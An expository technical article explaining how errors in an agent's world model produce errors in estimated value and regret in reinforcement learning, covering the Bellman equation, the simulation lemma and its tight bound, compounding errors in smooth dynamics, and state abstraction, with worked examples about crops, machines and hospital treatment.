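# How inaccurate world models distort judgements of value, and how to assess value when the model cannot be checked

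## Agents, world models and value

A world model is an agent's internal account of what states are possible and what follows from each action. The agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, uses the model to judge situations and plans before committing to any of them. Every model simplifies the world and most get part of it wrong, so some of the agent's judgements are wrong too. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning to act from rewards, has the most exact vocabulary for this problem. Decision analysts, economists, psychologists and philosophers have also encountered it, and each field describes it in its own terms.

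*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses "world model" in the sense usual in reinforcement learning, to mean an approximation of how the environment moves from one state to the next under each action. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any representation of the current state. A photograph of a chessboard is a world model only in the looser sense, while the rules of chess plus a guess at how the opponent replies make one in the stricter sense. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a world model as a compression of experience that is simple enough to simulate and rich enough to act on, so even a good one omits some details by design.

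### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

The standard terms come from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step the agent is in some state, a description of the situation at one moment. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and finds itself in a new state. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "State" can refer to the actual situation or to the model's representation of it, and the two can differ. In one of the book's examples, a robot that collects empty cans has only two battery states, high and low, though a real battery can hold any charge in between.

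Reward measures how good a single step is. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from following that policy from that state onwards, with later rewards counting less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward keeps about a third of its worth after ten steps and about half a percent after fifty. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, the discounted total 1 + γ + γ² + … is 1/(1−γ). Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of steps ahead that count, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

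The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the relation:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that this action brings reward r and leads to state s′. The sum runs over all actions, rewards and next states. The value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

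Sutton and Barto work this through on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent moves at random and γ is 0.9. The middle square has neighbours with values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, and moving out of it brings no reward. The neighbours' average value is 0.75, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to the book's value of 0.7 for the middle square. Another square gives a reward of 10 for any move out of it, but its value is only 8.8 because the move lands the agent at the edge of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the wall and receive a penalty.

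An agent rarely knows the true p, so it solves the same equation with its own model's probabilities and rewards. The result may differ from the true value, and the difference is the value error. Because the value of each state depends on the values of its successors, a mistake about a distant state affects the agent's estimate of the present state's value, and such mistakes can add up over a long horizon.

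An agent can have a world model without a separate component for it. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent can pursue multi-step goals, an observer could recover an approximate world model from its policy alone. Similarly, a person may act on a picture of the world she has never put into words, including its errors.

### Where a model can be wrong

A farmer has one field and a choice of two crops. Crop A yields 100 in a wet year and 20 in a dry one. Crop B yields 60 in either. The true chance of a wet year is 0.4. Yield is the reward and the horizon is a single season, so the value of sowing a crop is its expected yield.

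The farmer may be wrong about what an action will lead to, most simply by misjudging the chance of rain. Sutton and Barto list some ordinary causes of such errors: the agent may have seen too few samples of a random environment, a learned rule may generalise badly beyond its data, or the world may have changed since the agent last observed it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, add deliberate simplification of the model as another cause.

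She may also forecast the harvest correctly but misjudge how good it is, for instance by overlooking a fall in the price of crop A. Programs that learn to simulate video games can similarly draw nearly every frame well but miss the one event that earns the reward, such as a ball touching a paddle. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026), a preprint, tested three released families of models for this weakness on 26 Atari games, by replacing selected predicted transitions with the true ones and measuring how far the error in total reward fell. Around one reward in the submarine game Seaquest, correcting three selected transitions removed almost all the error, while correcting three random ones removed little.

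A subtler fault is that a model can miss a distinction that matters. Suppose that three wet years in four bring steady rain and a yield of 130 from crop A, and the fourth brings a flood and a yield of 10. The farmer's figure of 100 is still the correct average for wet years. But in a spring when the river is already high, her model classes the year only as wet, so it assigns a value of 100 to a crop that is about to yield 10. Sutton and Barto require a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, but for most of their book they take a suitable state description as given, whereas people and programs have to build their own.

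A model's accuracy also depends on the situations it was learned from. Rainfall records from a valley may be a poor guide to rainfall on a hillside, and a program trained only on cautious driving has little basis for predicting a skid. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), another preprint, examined how this affects planning. Its planner ran candidate action sequences through a learned model and chose the one whose predicted end point was nearest the goal. When the training data covered a narrow range of actions, errors about other actions distorted the comparison, and the planner finished further from its goal. With varied enough data, this shortfall almost disappeared.

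### Value error and regret

The true chance of a wet year is 0.4, so crop A is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, less than the 60 from crop B. A farmer whose model puts the chance at 0.6 values A at 68 and sows it. Her value error is 16. Her regret, the true value lost by choosing the option that is best under her model instead of the one that is actually best, is 60 − 52 = 8. A farmer whose model puts the chance at 0.2 values A at 36. Her value error is also 16, in the other direction, but her regret is zero because she still sows B.

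| Chance of a wet year in the model | Value assigned to A | Value error for A | Crop sown | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | −16 | B | 0 |
| 0.4 (true) | 52 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 0.49 | 59.2 | +7.2 | B | 0 |
| 0.51 | 60.8 | +8.8 | A | 8 |
| 0.6 | 68 | +16 | A | 8 |

Value error grows smoothly as the model becomes less accurate, but regret stays at zero until the chance passes 0.5. The model then ranks the two crops in the wrong order (a value inversion), and regret jumps to 8. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint under review, proves an extreme version of this for planning over several steps: an arbitrarily small error in predicted transitions can reverse a choice, and the largest possible error can leave the value of every policy exact.

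Value error still limits regret. Lobel and Parr show that regret cannot exceed the value error of the truly best policy plus the value error of the policy the model ranks highest. The model ranks its top policy at least as high as the truly best one, so the top-ranked policy can be worse by at most the amount the model underrates the best policy plus the amount it overrates the top-ranked one. At 0.6 the farmer's model values B exactly right and overrates A by 16, so her regret can be at most 16. It is actually 8, because the first 8 points of the error only bring A level with B. At 0.2, B is both the best crop and the one the model ranks highest, and the model values it exactly right, so the limit is zero regardless of the error about A.

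Small value errors everywhere thus guarantee small regret, but small regret is no evidence that the values are accurate. An error that is harmless in one decision can do damage in another. Suppose a neighbour offers the second farmer, who puts the chance of rain at 0.2, a lease at 45 on a field where only crop A will grow. She values the harvest at 36 and declines. The harvest is worth 52, so the same error about the chance of rain costs her 7.

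Many decisions, like the farmer's, depend on whether the probability of some event passes a threshold (0.5 in the farmer's case). Dominitz and Manski (2025) study such decisions in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, with cases from medicine, bail and lending. One American guideline recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 0.0166. A prediction of 0.015 for a woman whose true risk is 0.005 is three times too high but does not change the recommendation, while a prediction of 0.017 for a true risk of 0.016 is nearly right but does.

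Dominitz and Manski compute regret as the probability of a wrong choice, across all the data a decision maker might have collected, times the loss from that choice. A farmer who relies on the share of wet years in the last five will wrongly sow A if three or more were wet, which happens about 32 percent of the time. Her regret before she sees the records is 0.32 × 8, or roughly 2.5. They also allow for a misspecified model, which cannot describe the world correctly under any settings. Its estimates generally settle on wrong probabilities however much data arrives, and some regret commonly remains.

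Energy storage provides a similar example, with prices instead of rain. *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage* (2023) describes two price forecasts that are equally far from the true prices. Only one leads the operator to the same buying and selling schedule as the true prices would, so the two forecasts result in different regret. However, *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) points out that when costs are linear, training a predictor to reduce its squared error can also reduce expected regret.

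Regret in this sense compares a choice with the best choice given the true chances, not with the best choice in hindsight. A farmer who sows B and then gets a wet year has missed 40, but her regret is zero because B was the best choice given those chances. Some authors use the word for another quantity. In *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026), it coincides with the expected value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain on average by knowing the outcome before choosing. A farmer who knew each year's weather in advance would average 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, so that quantity is 76 − 60 = 16 here, even for a farmer whose model is perfect.

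### Why the model often cannot be checked

The natural remedy is to test the model with a real trial, an observation of the true outcome rather than the one the model predicts. Often no such trial is available when the decision is made.

Value depends on future outcomes, so checking it can take a long time. The farmer learns little from one wet year, since wet years are common whether the chance is 0.4 or 0.6. She needs about 65 years of records, and a stable climate throughout, for the share of wet years to fall on the correct side of one half with 95 percent probability. A complete check of a single value would take even longer. With yearly steps and γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 years, so the check would take a century or more.

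Other outcomes are too expensive or dangerous to try. Luo and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has done best in video games, where a program can fail an enormous number of times without harm, and that errors in the real world are never welcome. People build models largely so that their mistakes do less damage. The demand for a model is therefore greatest where checking it would be most expensive or dangerous. For example, no operator runs a reactor to destruction to test a model of how reactors fail.

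Sometimes the outcome happens and the agent never sees it. A charity may want its grants to make people in distant villages healthier, but receive only receipts for medicine delivered. It cannot learn from more receipts whether anyone recovered.

The last obstacle is that an agent sees the results of only the options it chooses. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a judge does not find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose that crop A yields 150 in a wet year, but the farmer's model still uses 100. A is then worth 72, so she ought to sow it, but she sows B and harvests the 60 that her model predicted. Because her harvest matches the forecast every year, she does not discover that she is losing an average of 12 a year by not sowing A.

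Sutton and Barto demonstrate the same trap with a program in a maze. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path to the goal opened while the old one stayed in place. The program never switched to the shorter path. Its model contained no shortcut, so more planning made the program less likely to explore and find it.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They construct a family of possible worlds in which the same agent, with the same model, would produce identical records over any number of attempts. In one of these worlds the model accounts for all of the agent's loss, and in another the agent's decision rule does. Because the records are identical, no analysis of them can distinguish the two worlds. This can hold even if the model is exactly right about everything the agent does, because the ambiguity then lies entirely in actions it has never tried. The result applies only to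 passive observation. An agent that deliberately tries the neglected action can recover the missing information, provided it can bear the possible loss.

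## How prediction errors add up to errors in value

An agent that cannot wait decades to check a value can often check its model one step at a time. A farmer, for example, sees every autumn whether her forecast for that year was right. But a model that is accurate over single steps can still misjudge value, because it forecasts distant steps from its own earlier forecasts. An error in its prediction for tomorrow becomes part of the input to its prediction for the day after. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives this compounding of errors as one reason locally accurate models fail over long horizons.

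### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the basic result, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted to know how often a program must try each action in a state before it can rely on plans made with its model. They showed that if every reward and transition probability in the model is close enough to the truth, the value of any policy in the model is within a chosen tolerance of its true value. Halving the tolerance requires probabilities about four times as accurate, which in their analysis takes about 16 times as many visits to each state.

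Their proof follows whole paths through the states. It sets aside paths that include a very rare transition, since these contribute little to the total. On the remaining paths, each step adds at most a small percentage error to the path's estimated probability, and these errors compound along the path. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a textbook, also starts from whole paths, then breaks the difference in value down into errors at single steps.

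A shorter proof, which Lobel and Parr set out, starts from the Bellman equation. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Two numbers describe the model's accuracy. The largest error in the expected reward of any state is ε_R. The largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states is δ. If the true chances are 70 percent rain and 30 percent dry, and the model has 60 and 40, then δ is 0.1. (Lobel and Parr use the sum of the absolute differences, which is 2δ.)

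For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation holds in the world, with rewards R and transition probabilities P, and also in the model, with R̂ and P̂:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtract the true value from the model's value, then add and subtract γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′). The value error splits into three parts:

V̂(s) − V(s) = [R̂(s) − R(s)] + γ Σ [P̂(s′|s) − P(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

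- The reward error at the present step is at most ε_R.
- The transition error at the present step is at most γδ/(1−γ). At worst, the model shifts a share δ of the probability between a worthless state and one worth 1/(1−γ).
- The value error inherited from the next state is at most γE, where E is the largest value error in any state.

The largest error must obey the same limit, so E ≤ ε_R + γδ/(1−γ) + γE. Moving γE to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the usual form of the lemma:

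E ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), multiplies the reward error once and the transition error twice. A wrong reward affects only the step on which it occurs, but a wrong transition puts the agent in the wrong state, so every later reward may be wrong too. A plan of ten steps contains 45 pairs of an earlier step, where the transition can go wrong, and a later step, where the reward may be wrong as a result. A plan of twenty steps contains 190. Lobel and Parr's formula for a plan of H steps without discounting is ε_R·H + δ·H(H−1)/2, where H(H−1)/2 is the number of these pairs. Going from ten steps to twenty doubles the reward part and multiplies the transition part by 4.2. Luo and colleagues therefore treat reward error as less serious than transition error.

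### Where the proof overcounts

When the horizon is long, this bound rules out very little, even for a model that is nearly right. Lobel and Parr show this with a two-state example, which can be pictured as a machine that earns 1 a day while it runs and nothing once it has broken down. If the real machine never breaks down and γ is 0.99 per day, it is worth 1/(1−0.99) = 100. Now suppose the model adds a 1 percent chance each day of a permanent breakdown. In the model, V̂ = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V̂, so the machine is worth only 50.25, and the value error is −49.75. The rewards are correct and δ is 0.01, so the lemma allows an error of 0.99 × 0.01/0.01² = 99, although values in this example can only range from 0 to 100.

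Lobel and Parr explain the halving by noting that a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1 percent chance each day that the earnings stop for good. The imagined breakdown adds a second daily chance of about the same size, which roughly halves how long the earnings are expected to last.

The opposite mistake is just as large. If the machine does have a 1 percent chance of breaking down each day and the model leaves it out, the model assigns a value of 100 to a machine worth 50.25. A model that always predicts another day of running is right on 99 running days in 100. The machine has about a 74 percent chance of getting through its first 30 days without breaking down, so a month of records will often contain no sign of the mistake.

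The proof overcounts because it adds a new δ of misplaced probability at every step, even though probability that is already misplaced cannot be misplaced again. At 1 percent a step, the total reaches 100 percent after 100 steps, which is all the probability there is, and 200 percent after 200.

Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the world and the model. The overlap at step t is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the state's two probabilities at that step, one in the world and one in the model. Both start in the same state, so the overlap is 1 at first. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of it, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1−δ)^t. If δ is 0.01, this lower bound is about 37 percent after 100 steps and 13 percent after 200.

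On the overlapping part, the expected rewards in the world and in the model differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, at worst one of them yields 1 and the other yields 0. The expected reward at step t can therefore be wrong by at most 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−δ)^t. Discounting this and summing over all steps gives the tight bound:

E ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−δ))

For the machine, this is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75, which is exactly the error. No smaller limit could hold for every model with the same ε_R and δ, because the machine's error would exceed it.

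The table compares the two bounds for a model with correct rewards and δ = 0.01.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Over short horizons the older bound and the tight one nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the older bound is the best straight-line approximation to the tight one when errors are small. But at a discount factor of 0.999, the older bound is ten times the largest value any state could have. Even the tight bound is not very reassuring, because the guarantee on regret adds the value errors of two policies. At a discount factor of 0.99, that guarantee is 99.5 out of a possible 100.

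### An exact formula for the error

Both bounds assume that the model is as wrong as it can be wherever that does most harm. A small change to the derivation gives the actual error. This time, add and subtract γ Σ P(s′|s) V̂(s′), so that the inherited error goes with the true probabilities:

V̂(s) − V(s) = e(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

e(s) = R̂(s) − R(s) + γ Σ [P̂(s′|s) − P(s′|s)] V̂(s′)

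The quantity e(s) is the model residual. It measures how far the model's errors over one step lead it to overrate state s, taking the model's own values for the states that follow. The error at the next state splits up in the same way, and so does the one after that. The total is the residual now, plus γ times the expected residual one step later, plus γ² times the one after, and so on, with each state occurring as often as it does in the real world. In short:

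value error = 1/(1−γ) × the average residual over the states the policy really visits

The average gives later visits less weight, as set by the discount factor. In their preprint *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), Ariq and Ahmad give the identity with the opposite sign and treat it as standard. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains an earlier version, also as an exact equality. Subtracting the identity for one policy from the identity for another gives the error in comparing the two policies.

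In the example of the machine whose breakdowns the model leaves out, the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability while the machine runs. It puts that probability on a state it values at 100 instead of a state worth nothing, so the residual is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. After a breakdown the model is correct and the residual is zero. The machine is running for 50.25 percent of the discounted time, so the average residual is 0.4975. Multiplying by 100 gives the value error of 49.75.

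A state that the policy never reaches in the real environment has zero weight in this average, so its residual adds nothing to the error in value, however wrong the model is about what would happen there.

A state the agent never visits can still matter if the model wrongly predicts that the agent will reach it, because the model's value for that state then enters the residual of a state the agent does visit. In the first version of the machine example, the breakdown never happens, but the model's value depends on the earnings it assigns to a broken machine. If the model also wrongly assigned a broken machine earnings of 1 a day, the value error would disappear. Errors about unvisited states are therefore harmless as long as the model is right about the transitions out of visited states.

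The same weighting makes average accuracy a poor guide. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can visit repeatedly. They recommend judging a simulator by its errors in the states that the policies of interest visit, and by how much those errors affect value. One of their examples is a room with a television showing static. A model that ignores the static predicts the picture badly, but it values every policy correctly if the static does not affect reward.

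The policy also determines which states' prediction errors affect the value estimate. The recorded data usually come from one policy, while the agent is valuing another. Luo and colleagues describe a second version of the simulation lemma for this case. It replaces the worst error in any state with the average error over the recorded data, and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data.

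### Bounds for smooth dynamics

Overlap is a poor measure when states are positions or speeds. If a ball lands at 2.00 metres and the model predicts 2.01, the two outcomes do not overlap, so δ is 1 even though the prediction is only 1 centimetre off. Researchers instead measure the distance between the predicted state and the true one, and assume that similar states lead to similar next states.

Let ε be the largest error in distance over one step. Let L be the largest factor by which a step can stretch a gap that already exists (the Lipschitz constant). Each step multiplies the old gap by at most L and adds at most ε, so after H steps the gap is at most

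ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

where the expression on the right applies if L is not exactly 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits this growth rate to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the plan has 50 steps. The gap is at most 0.10 if L is 0.9, 0.50 if L is 1, and 11.6 if L is 1.1. Over a long plan, a small difference in L can matter more than a large improvement in one-step accuracy.

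Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, a preprint, turn this into a limit on value error when the dynamics involve no chance. Their growth factor, K here, includes the policy's response, because an agent that misjudges its state also picks a slightly different action, which widens the gap. Let c be the rate at which reward changes with the state when the agent follows the policy. The bound is

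value error ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γ·c·ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1−γK)]

where ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in reward and in the predicted state. The reward part is the same as in the simulation lemma. If K is 1, the other part again contains the square of the horizon. With γ at 0.99 and c at 1, the multiplier on ε_dyn is about 908 when K is 0.9, 9,900 when K is 1, and 990,000 when K is 1.01. Once K reaches 1/γ, just above 1.01, the bound no longer applies, because gaps can grow as fast as discounting shrinks their weight. Timor and colleagues leave that case open. They also warn that making a learned model smoother, which lowers K, may make its one-step predictions worse.

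*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026), another preprint, studies models of networks, such as a set of software agents and the tools they call. It bounds the error over a fixed number of steps, so the bound still applies when errors grow faster than discounting shrinks them. In that case, the bound rises more than proportionally with the number of steps. The bound's growth factor is the product of two numbers, one for how densely the network is connected and one for how strongly the learned model amplifies its input. If the model must also predict which links will exist, errors about links cause errors about nodes and vice versa, and together they can grow faster than either would alone.

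Prediction errors do not have to grow exponentially. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a model that predicts the change from one state to the next and rescales its internal signals to limit the size of each predicted change. The predicted state can therefore drift from its starting point at most in proportion to the number of steps. This prevents runaway forecasts, but the limit depends on the size of the model's weights, not on its accuracy, so forecasts within the limit can still be wrong.

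All these results require smoothness, which many physical situations lack. A tennis ball that just clears the net and one that just fails to may be a millimetre apart at the net and several metres apart one second later. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that long forecasts are especially brittle when objects come into contact, partly for this reason.

### Cancellation, typical size and direction

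The bounds add up the sizes of errors and ignore their signs. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), which applies such a bound to a model for long-range planning, acknowledges that its bound may be too pessimistic because it assumes no cancellation. The exact identity keeps the signs, so an overestimate in one place can offset an underestimate in another. Suppose the model leaves out the machine's 1 percent breakdown rate but puts its daily earnings at 0.5025 when they are really 1. It then values the machine at 50.25, which is correct. The two values agree only while the policy stays the same. If the owner begins free maintenance that prevents all breakdowns, the machine's true value rises to 100, but the model still values it at 50.25.

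Errors cancel more dependably when they are random from step to step. If each step adds an independent error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and L is 1, the typical gap after 100 steps is about ten times the error from one step, while the bound allows a gap of a hundred times that error. Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that learn from simulated rewards. Random noise in those rewards leaves the learning signal correct on average, and running more simulations reduces the remaining scatter. A systematic bias in the rewards can distort the signal, and averaging over more simulations does not remove that distortion.

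Actual errors are often far below the bound. Timor and colleagues compared their bound with the true value error in 525 small test problems with deterministic dynamics. The error never exceeded the bound, and the median ratio of bound to error was about 65. In a few cases, the error came within 0.1% of the bound.

Song and Cai's experiments give more reason for caution in using such bounds as forecasts. Among seven kinds of network with 50 nodes each, the fully connected one had by far the largest estimated growth factor, about 225 per step, compared with 9 for a simple chain. But after 32 steps its median error was the smallest of the seven, about a third of the chain's. The network on which predictions diverged in all three trials had a moderate growth factor of about 24.

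A bound on the size of the error also doesn't show its direction. The model's value is too high if the model omits a rare disaster and too low if it omits a rare windfall. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value from many tends to select an overrated one, but the model can also badly underrate the best plan. Ariq and Ahmad ran 45 policies on a simulated walking robot for 500 steps each. The best policy scored 171, but their learned model predicted at most 136.5 for any policy, so it underrated the best one by at least 34.5.

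As with the farmer's crops, errors of the same size can cost different amounts depending on their direction. The bound is the same for both models, but if the machine is for sale at 70, a buyer whose model omits a real breakdown rate will buy it and lose nearly 20. A buyer whose model includes a breakdown rate that doesn't exist will turn it down and miss a gain of 30.

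## What a compressed model loses

An agent can misjudge value even when the probabilities and rewards in its model are accurate, if the model has too few states. A farmer whose model has only wet and dry years cannot value a flood year correctly, however good her statistics are. Compression that treats several different states as one is called state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes it as a function that assigns each true state to an abstract state. The agent sees only the abstract state when it chooses an action.

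A model can merge some states without losing any value. In one of Abel's examples, an agent has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Only its distance from the exit matters, so a model can merge all the squares in each row. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) reduces a similar grid of 10 rows and 4 columns from 40 states to 10 with no loss of value. The merged model cannot predict where in a row the agent will be, but no good decision depends on that. If there were a reward beside the left-hand wall, the same merge would lose value.

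### Which states a model can merge

An action value is the value of taking a particular action now and following a given policy afterwards. If that policy is the best one, the value is called an optimal action value. Abel sets out five criteria for merging, which Li, Walsh and Littman compared in 2006. The table lists them from strictest to loosest, and any merge that meets one criterion also meets those below it.

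| What the merged states have in common | Does planning with the merged model find a best policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chance of moving to each merged state | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Yes |
| Best action, and its value | Yes |
| Best action only | Not always |

The loosest criterion, which merges states that share a best action, fails because an agent also needs the values of states to choose between routes to them. Suppose two doors lead to two rooms, each containing a box. Opening the left-hand box gives a reward of 10 and opening the right-hand box gives 1, but going left carries a penalty of 0.5. The best action in either room is to open the box, so the criterion lets a model merge the rooms. The merged room has a single value, perhaps 5.5, whichever door the agent takes. The agent therefore goes right to avoid the penalty and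 gets 1 instead of 9.5.

Looser criteria also reduce the number of questions a model can answer. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a job that pays 9 now and a job that pays 10 after a year's work are both worth 9. If quitting immediately is worth nothing in either job, a model that merges states with the same optimal action values can treat the two jobs as one. But for someone who plans to quit before the year is out, the first job is worth 9 and the second is worth nothing. The merged model still gives the best policy, though it can give the wrong values for other policies.

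### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact matches are often rare, and finding them can require an agent to solve the very problem that the merging was supposed to simplify. Abel and colleagues therefore study approximate matches. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a model merges states only when their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action, they prove that

regret ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)²

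The proof has three steps, shown here with ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.95.

1. Averaging the states in a group moves each action value by at most ε. The model also relies on such averages at every later step, so the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1−γ), or 0.2.
2. The model may underrate the best action by 0.2 and overrate another by 0.2. Choosing the wrong one can therefore cost up to 0.4, even if the agent acts perfectly from then on.
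3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Discounting and adding these losses multiplies 0.4 by the effective horizon of 20, which gives 8.

The largest possible value is also 20, so a difference of 0.01 between merged states could make the agent lose up to two fifths of it. Once ε reaches 0.025, the bound is at least as large as the largest possible value, so it no longer limits the loss.

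An agent may find it easier to compare rewards and transitions than optimal action values. If the rewards of merged states differ by at most ε, and so do their chances of moving to each merged state, Abel and colleagues' bound is

regret ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S|−1))/(1−γ)³

where |S| is the number of original states. With 100 states and the same ε and γ, this comes to about 15,000, again out of a possible 20. The number of states appears because the criterion limits each difference in probability separately, and many small differences can add up to a large one. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (2020) limits their total instead, and its bound does not depend on the number of states.

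Limiting the total also lets the simulation lemma apply. The merged model then has a reward error of at most ε_R and misplaces at most a share δ of the probability. Regret is at most twice the lemma's bound on value error, or 2ε_R/(1−γ) + 2γδ/(1−γ)². If ε_R and δ are both 0.01, the regret bound is 8, the same as for merging on optimal action values.

Comparing rewards and transitions separately can still be stricter than necessary. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two kinds of error may cancel. A state with a slightly lower reward but slightly better prospects may have the same action value as its neighbour.

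Unlike exact matching, approximate matching can give results that depend on the order in which the program considers the states. Suppose that ε is 1 and three states have action values of 10, 10.8 and 11.6. The middle state can join either of the others, but all three cannot form one group. One remedy that Abel describes is to divide the scale into fixed intervals and merge states whose action values fall in the same intervals. Abel also cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the smallest possible set of merged states is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

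Abel and colleagues tested merging on optimal action values in five small simulated problems, with γ at 0.95. Besides the grid, they used a chain of 10 states and a minefield, where raising ε from zero reduced the number of states with little or no loss of value. In a taxi problem with 626 states, merging lost no value while ε was between 0.02 and 0.025, but above that range it lost value. The taxi is rewarded for delivering passengers, so it can lose all its reward if a merge hides something essential to the delivery. In a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical optimal action values, so exact merging removed none. Approximate merging removed states with a gradually increasing loss of value.

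In each case the program solved the full problem first and then merged states. The experiments therefore show how much these problems can be compressed, but not whether an agent could find the compressed model without already knowing the solution.

### Merging states that differ

These guarantees are of little use when the merged states are very different. Suppose that a treatment is worth +10 to 90 percent of patients and −50 to the other 10 percent, that leaving a patient untreated is worth 0, and that a hospital's model cannot tell the two groups apart. A merged state's reward is a weighted average of its members' rewards, which here is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is correct on average, but it is 6 too low for most patients and 54 too high for the rest.

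Because 4 is more than 0, the hospital treats everyone and gains an average of 4 per patient. If its model could separate the groups, it would treat only those who benefit and gain 0.9 × 10 = 9 per patient. A perfect test for the vulnerable group would therefore be worth up to 5 per patient. Comparing the average outcome with the forecast does not reveal the problem, since both are 4. The individual outcomes would show two groups, but not which group the next patient belongs to.

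The weights describe the mix of patients who come to the hospital, so they can change while the treatment stays the same. If the mix shifts to 80 percent who benefit and 20 percent who are harmed, the average value of treating everyone falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 per patient, but the model's estimate is still +4. Treating everyone stops being worthwhile once fewer than five patients in six benefit. A model with separate groups would need no correction, because +10 and −50 are still the right values, and the hospital would treat fewer people because fewer would benefit.

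Abel and colleagues' bounds hold for any choice of weights, because an average of nearly equal numbers is close to all of them. But the values for the two groups of patients are 10 and −50, so whether treatment appears worthwhile depends on the weights. Equal weights, which Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, would give (10 − 50)/2 = −20, and the hospital would treat nobody.

An agent's own policy can also change the mix. Suppose the hospital offers a second course with the same effects, and patients who were worse off after the first one never return. Then everyone who does return is in the group that benefits, so the second course is worth 10 per patient, but the model's estimate is still 4. No single pair of weights is right for both courses. Similarly, Abel points out that once a model has merged some states, there may be no fixed transition probabilities that reproduce every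 path through the real ones.

### Replacing a distribution with its average

A model can also compress a range of possible future outcomes into their average. Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, and a factory can make at most 100. The factory will sell 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so its expected sales are 75. A planner who replaces demand with its average of 100 expects to sell 100.

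The hospital's model at least gives the correct average value, because it averages the values themselves. The planner averages demand and then calculates sales from that average. This is reliable only if sales rise in proportion to demand over the whole range. Here sales stop rising at 100, so high demand adds less to them than low demand takes away. With a capacity of 150 or more, both methods would give expected sales of 100.

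By Jensen's inequality, using average demand overstates value if each extra unit of demand is worth less than the one before, and understates it if each extra unit is worth more. A backup supplier that serves only the demand above 100 would sell 50 half the time, or 25 on average, but the planner expects it to sell nothing, so she underrates the backup by as much as she overrates the factory.

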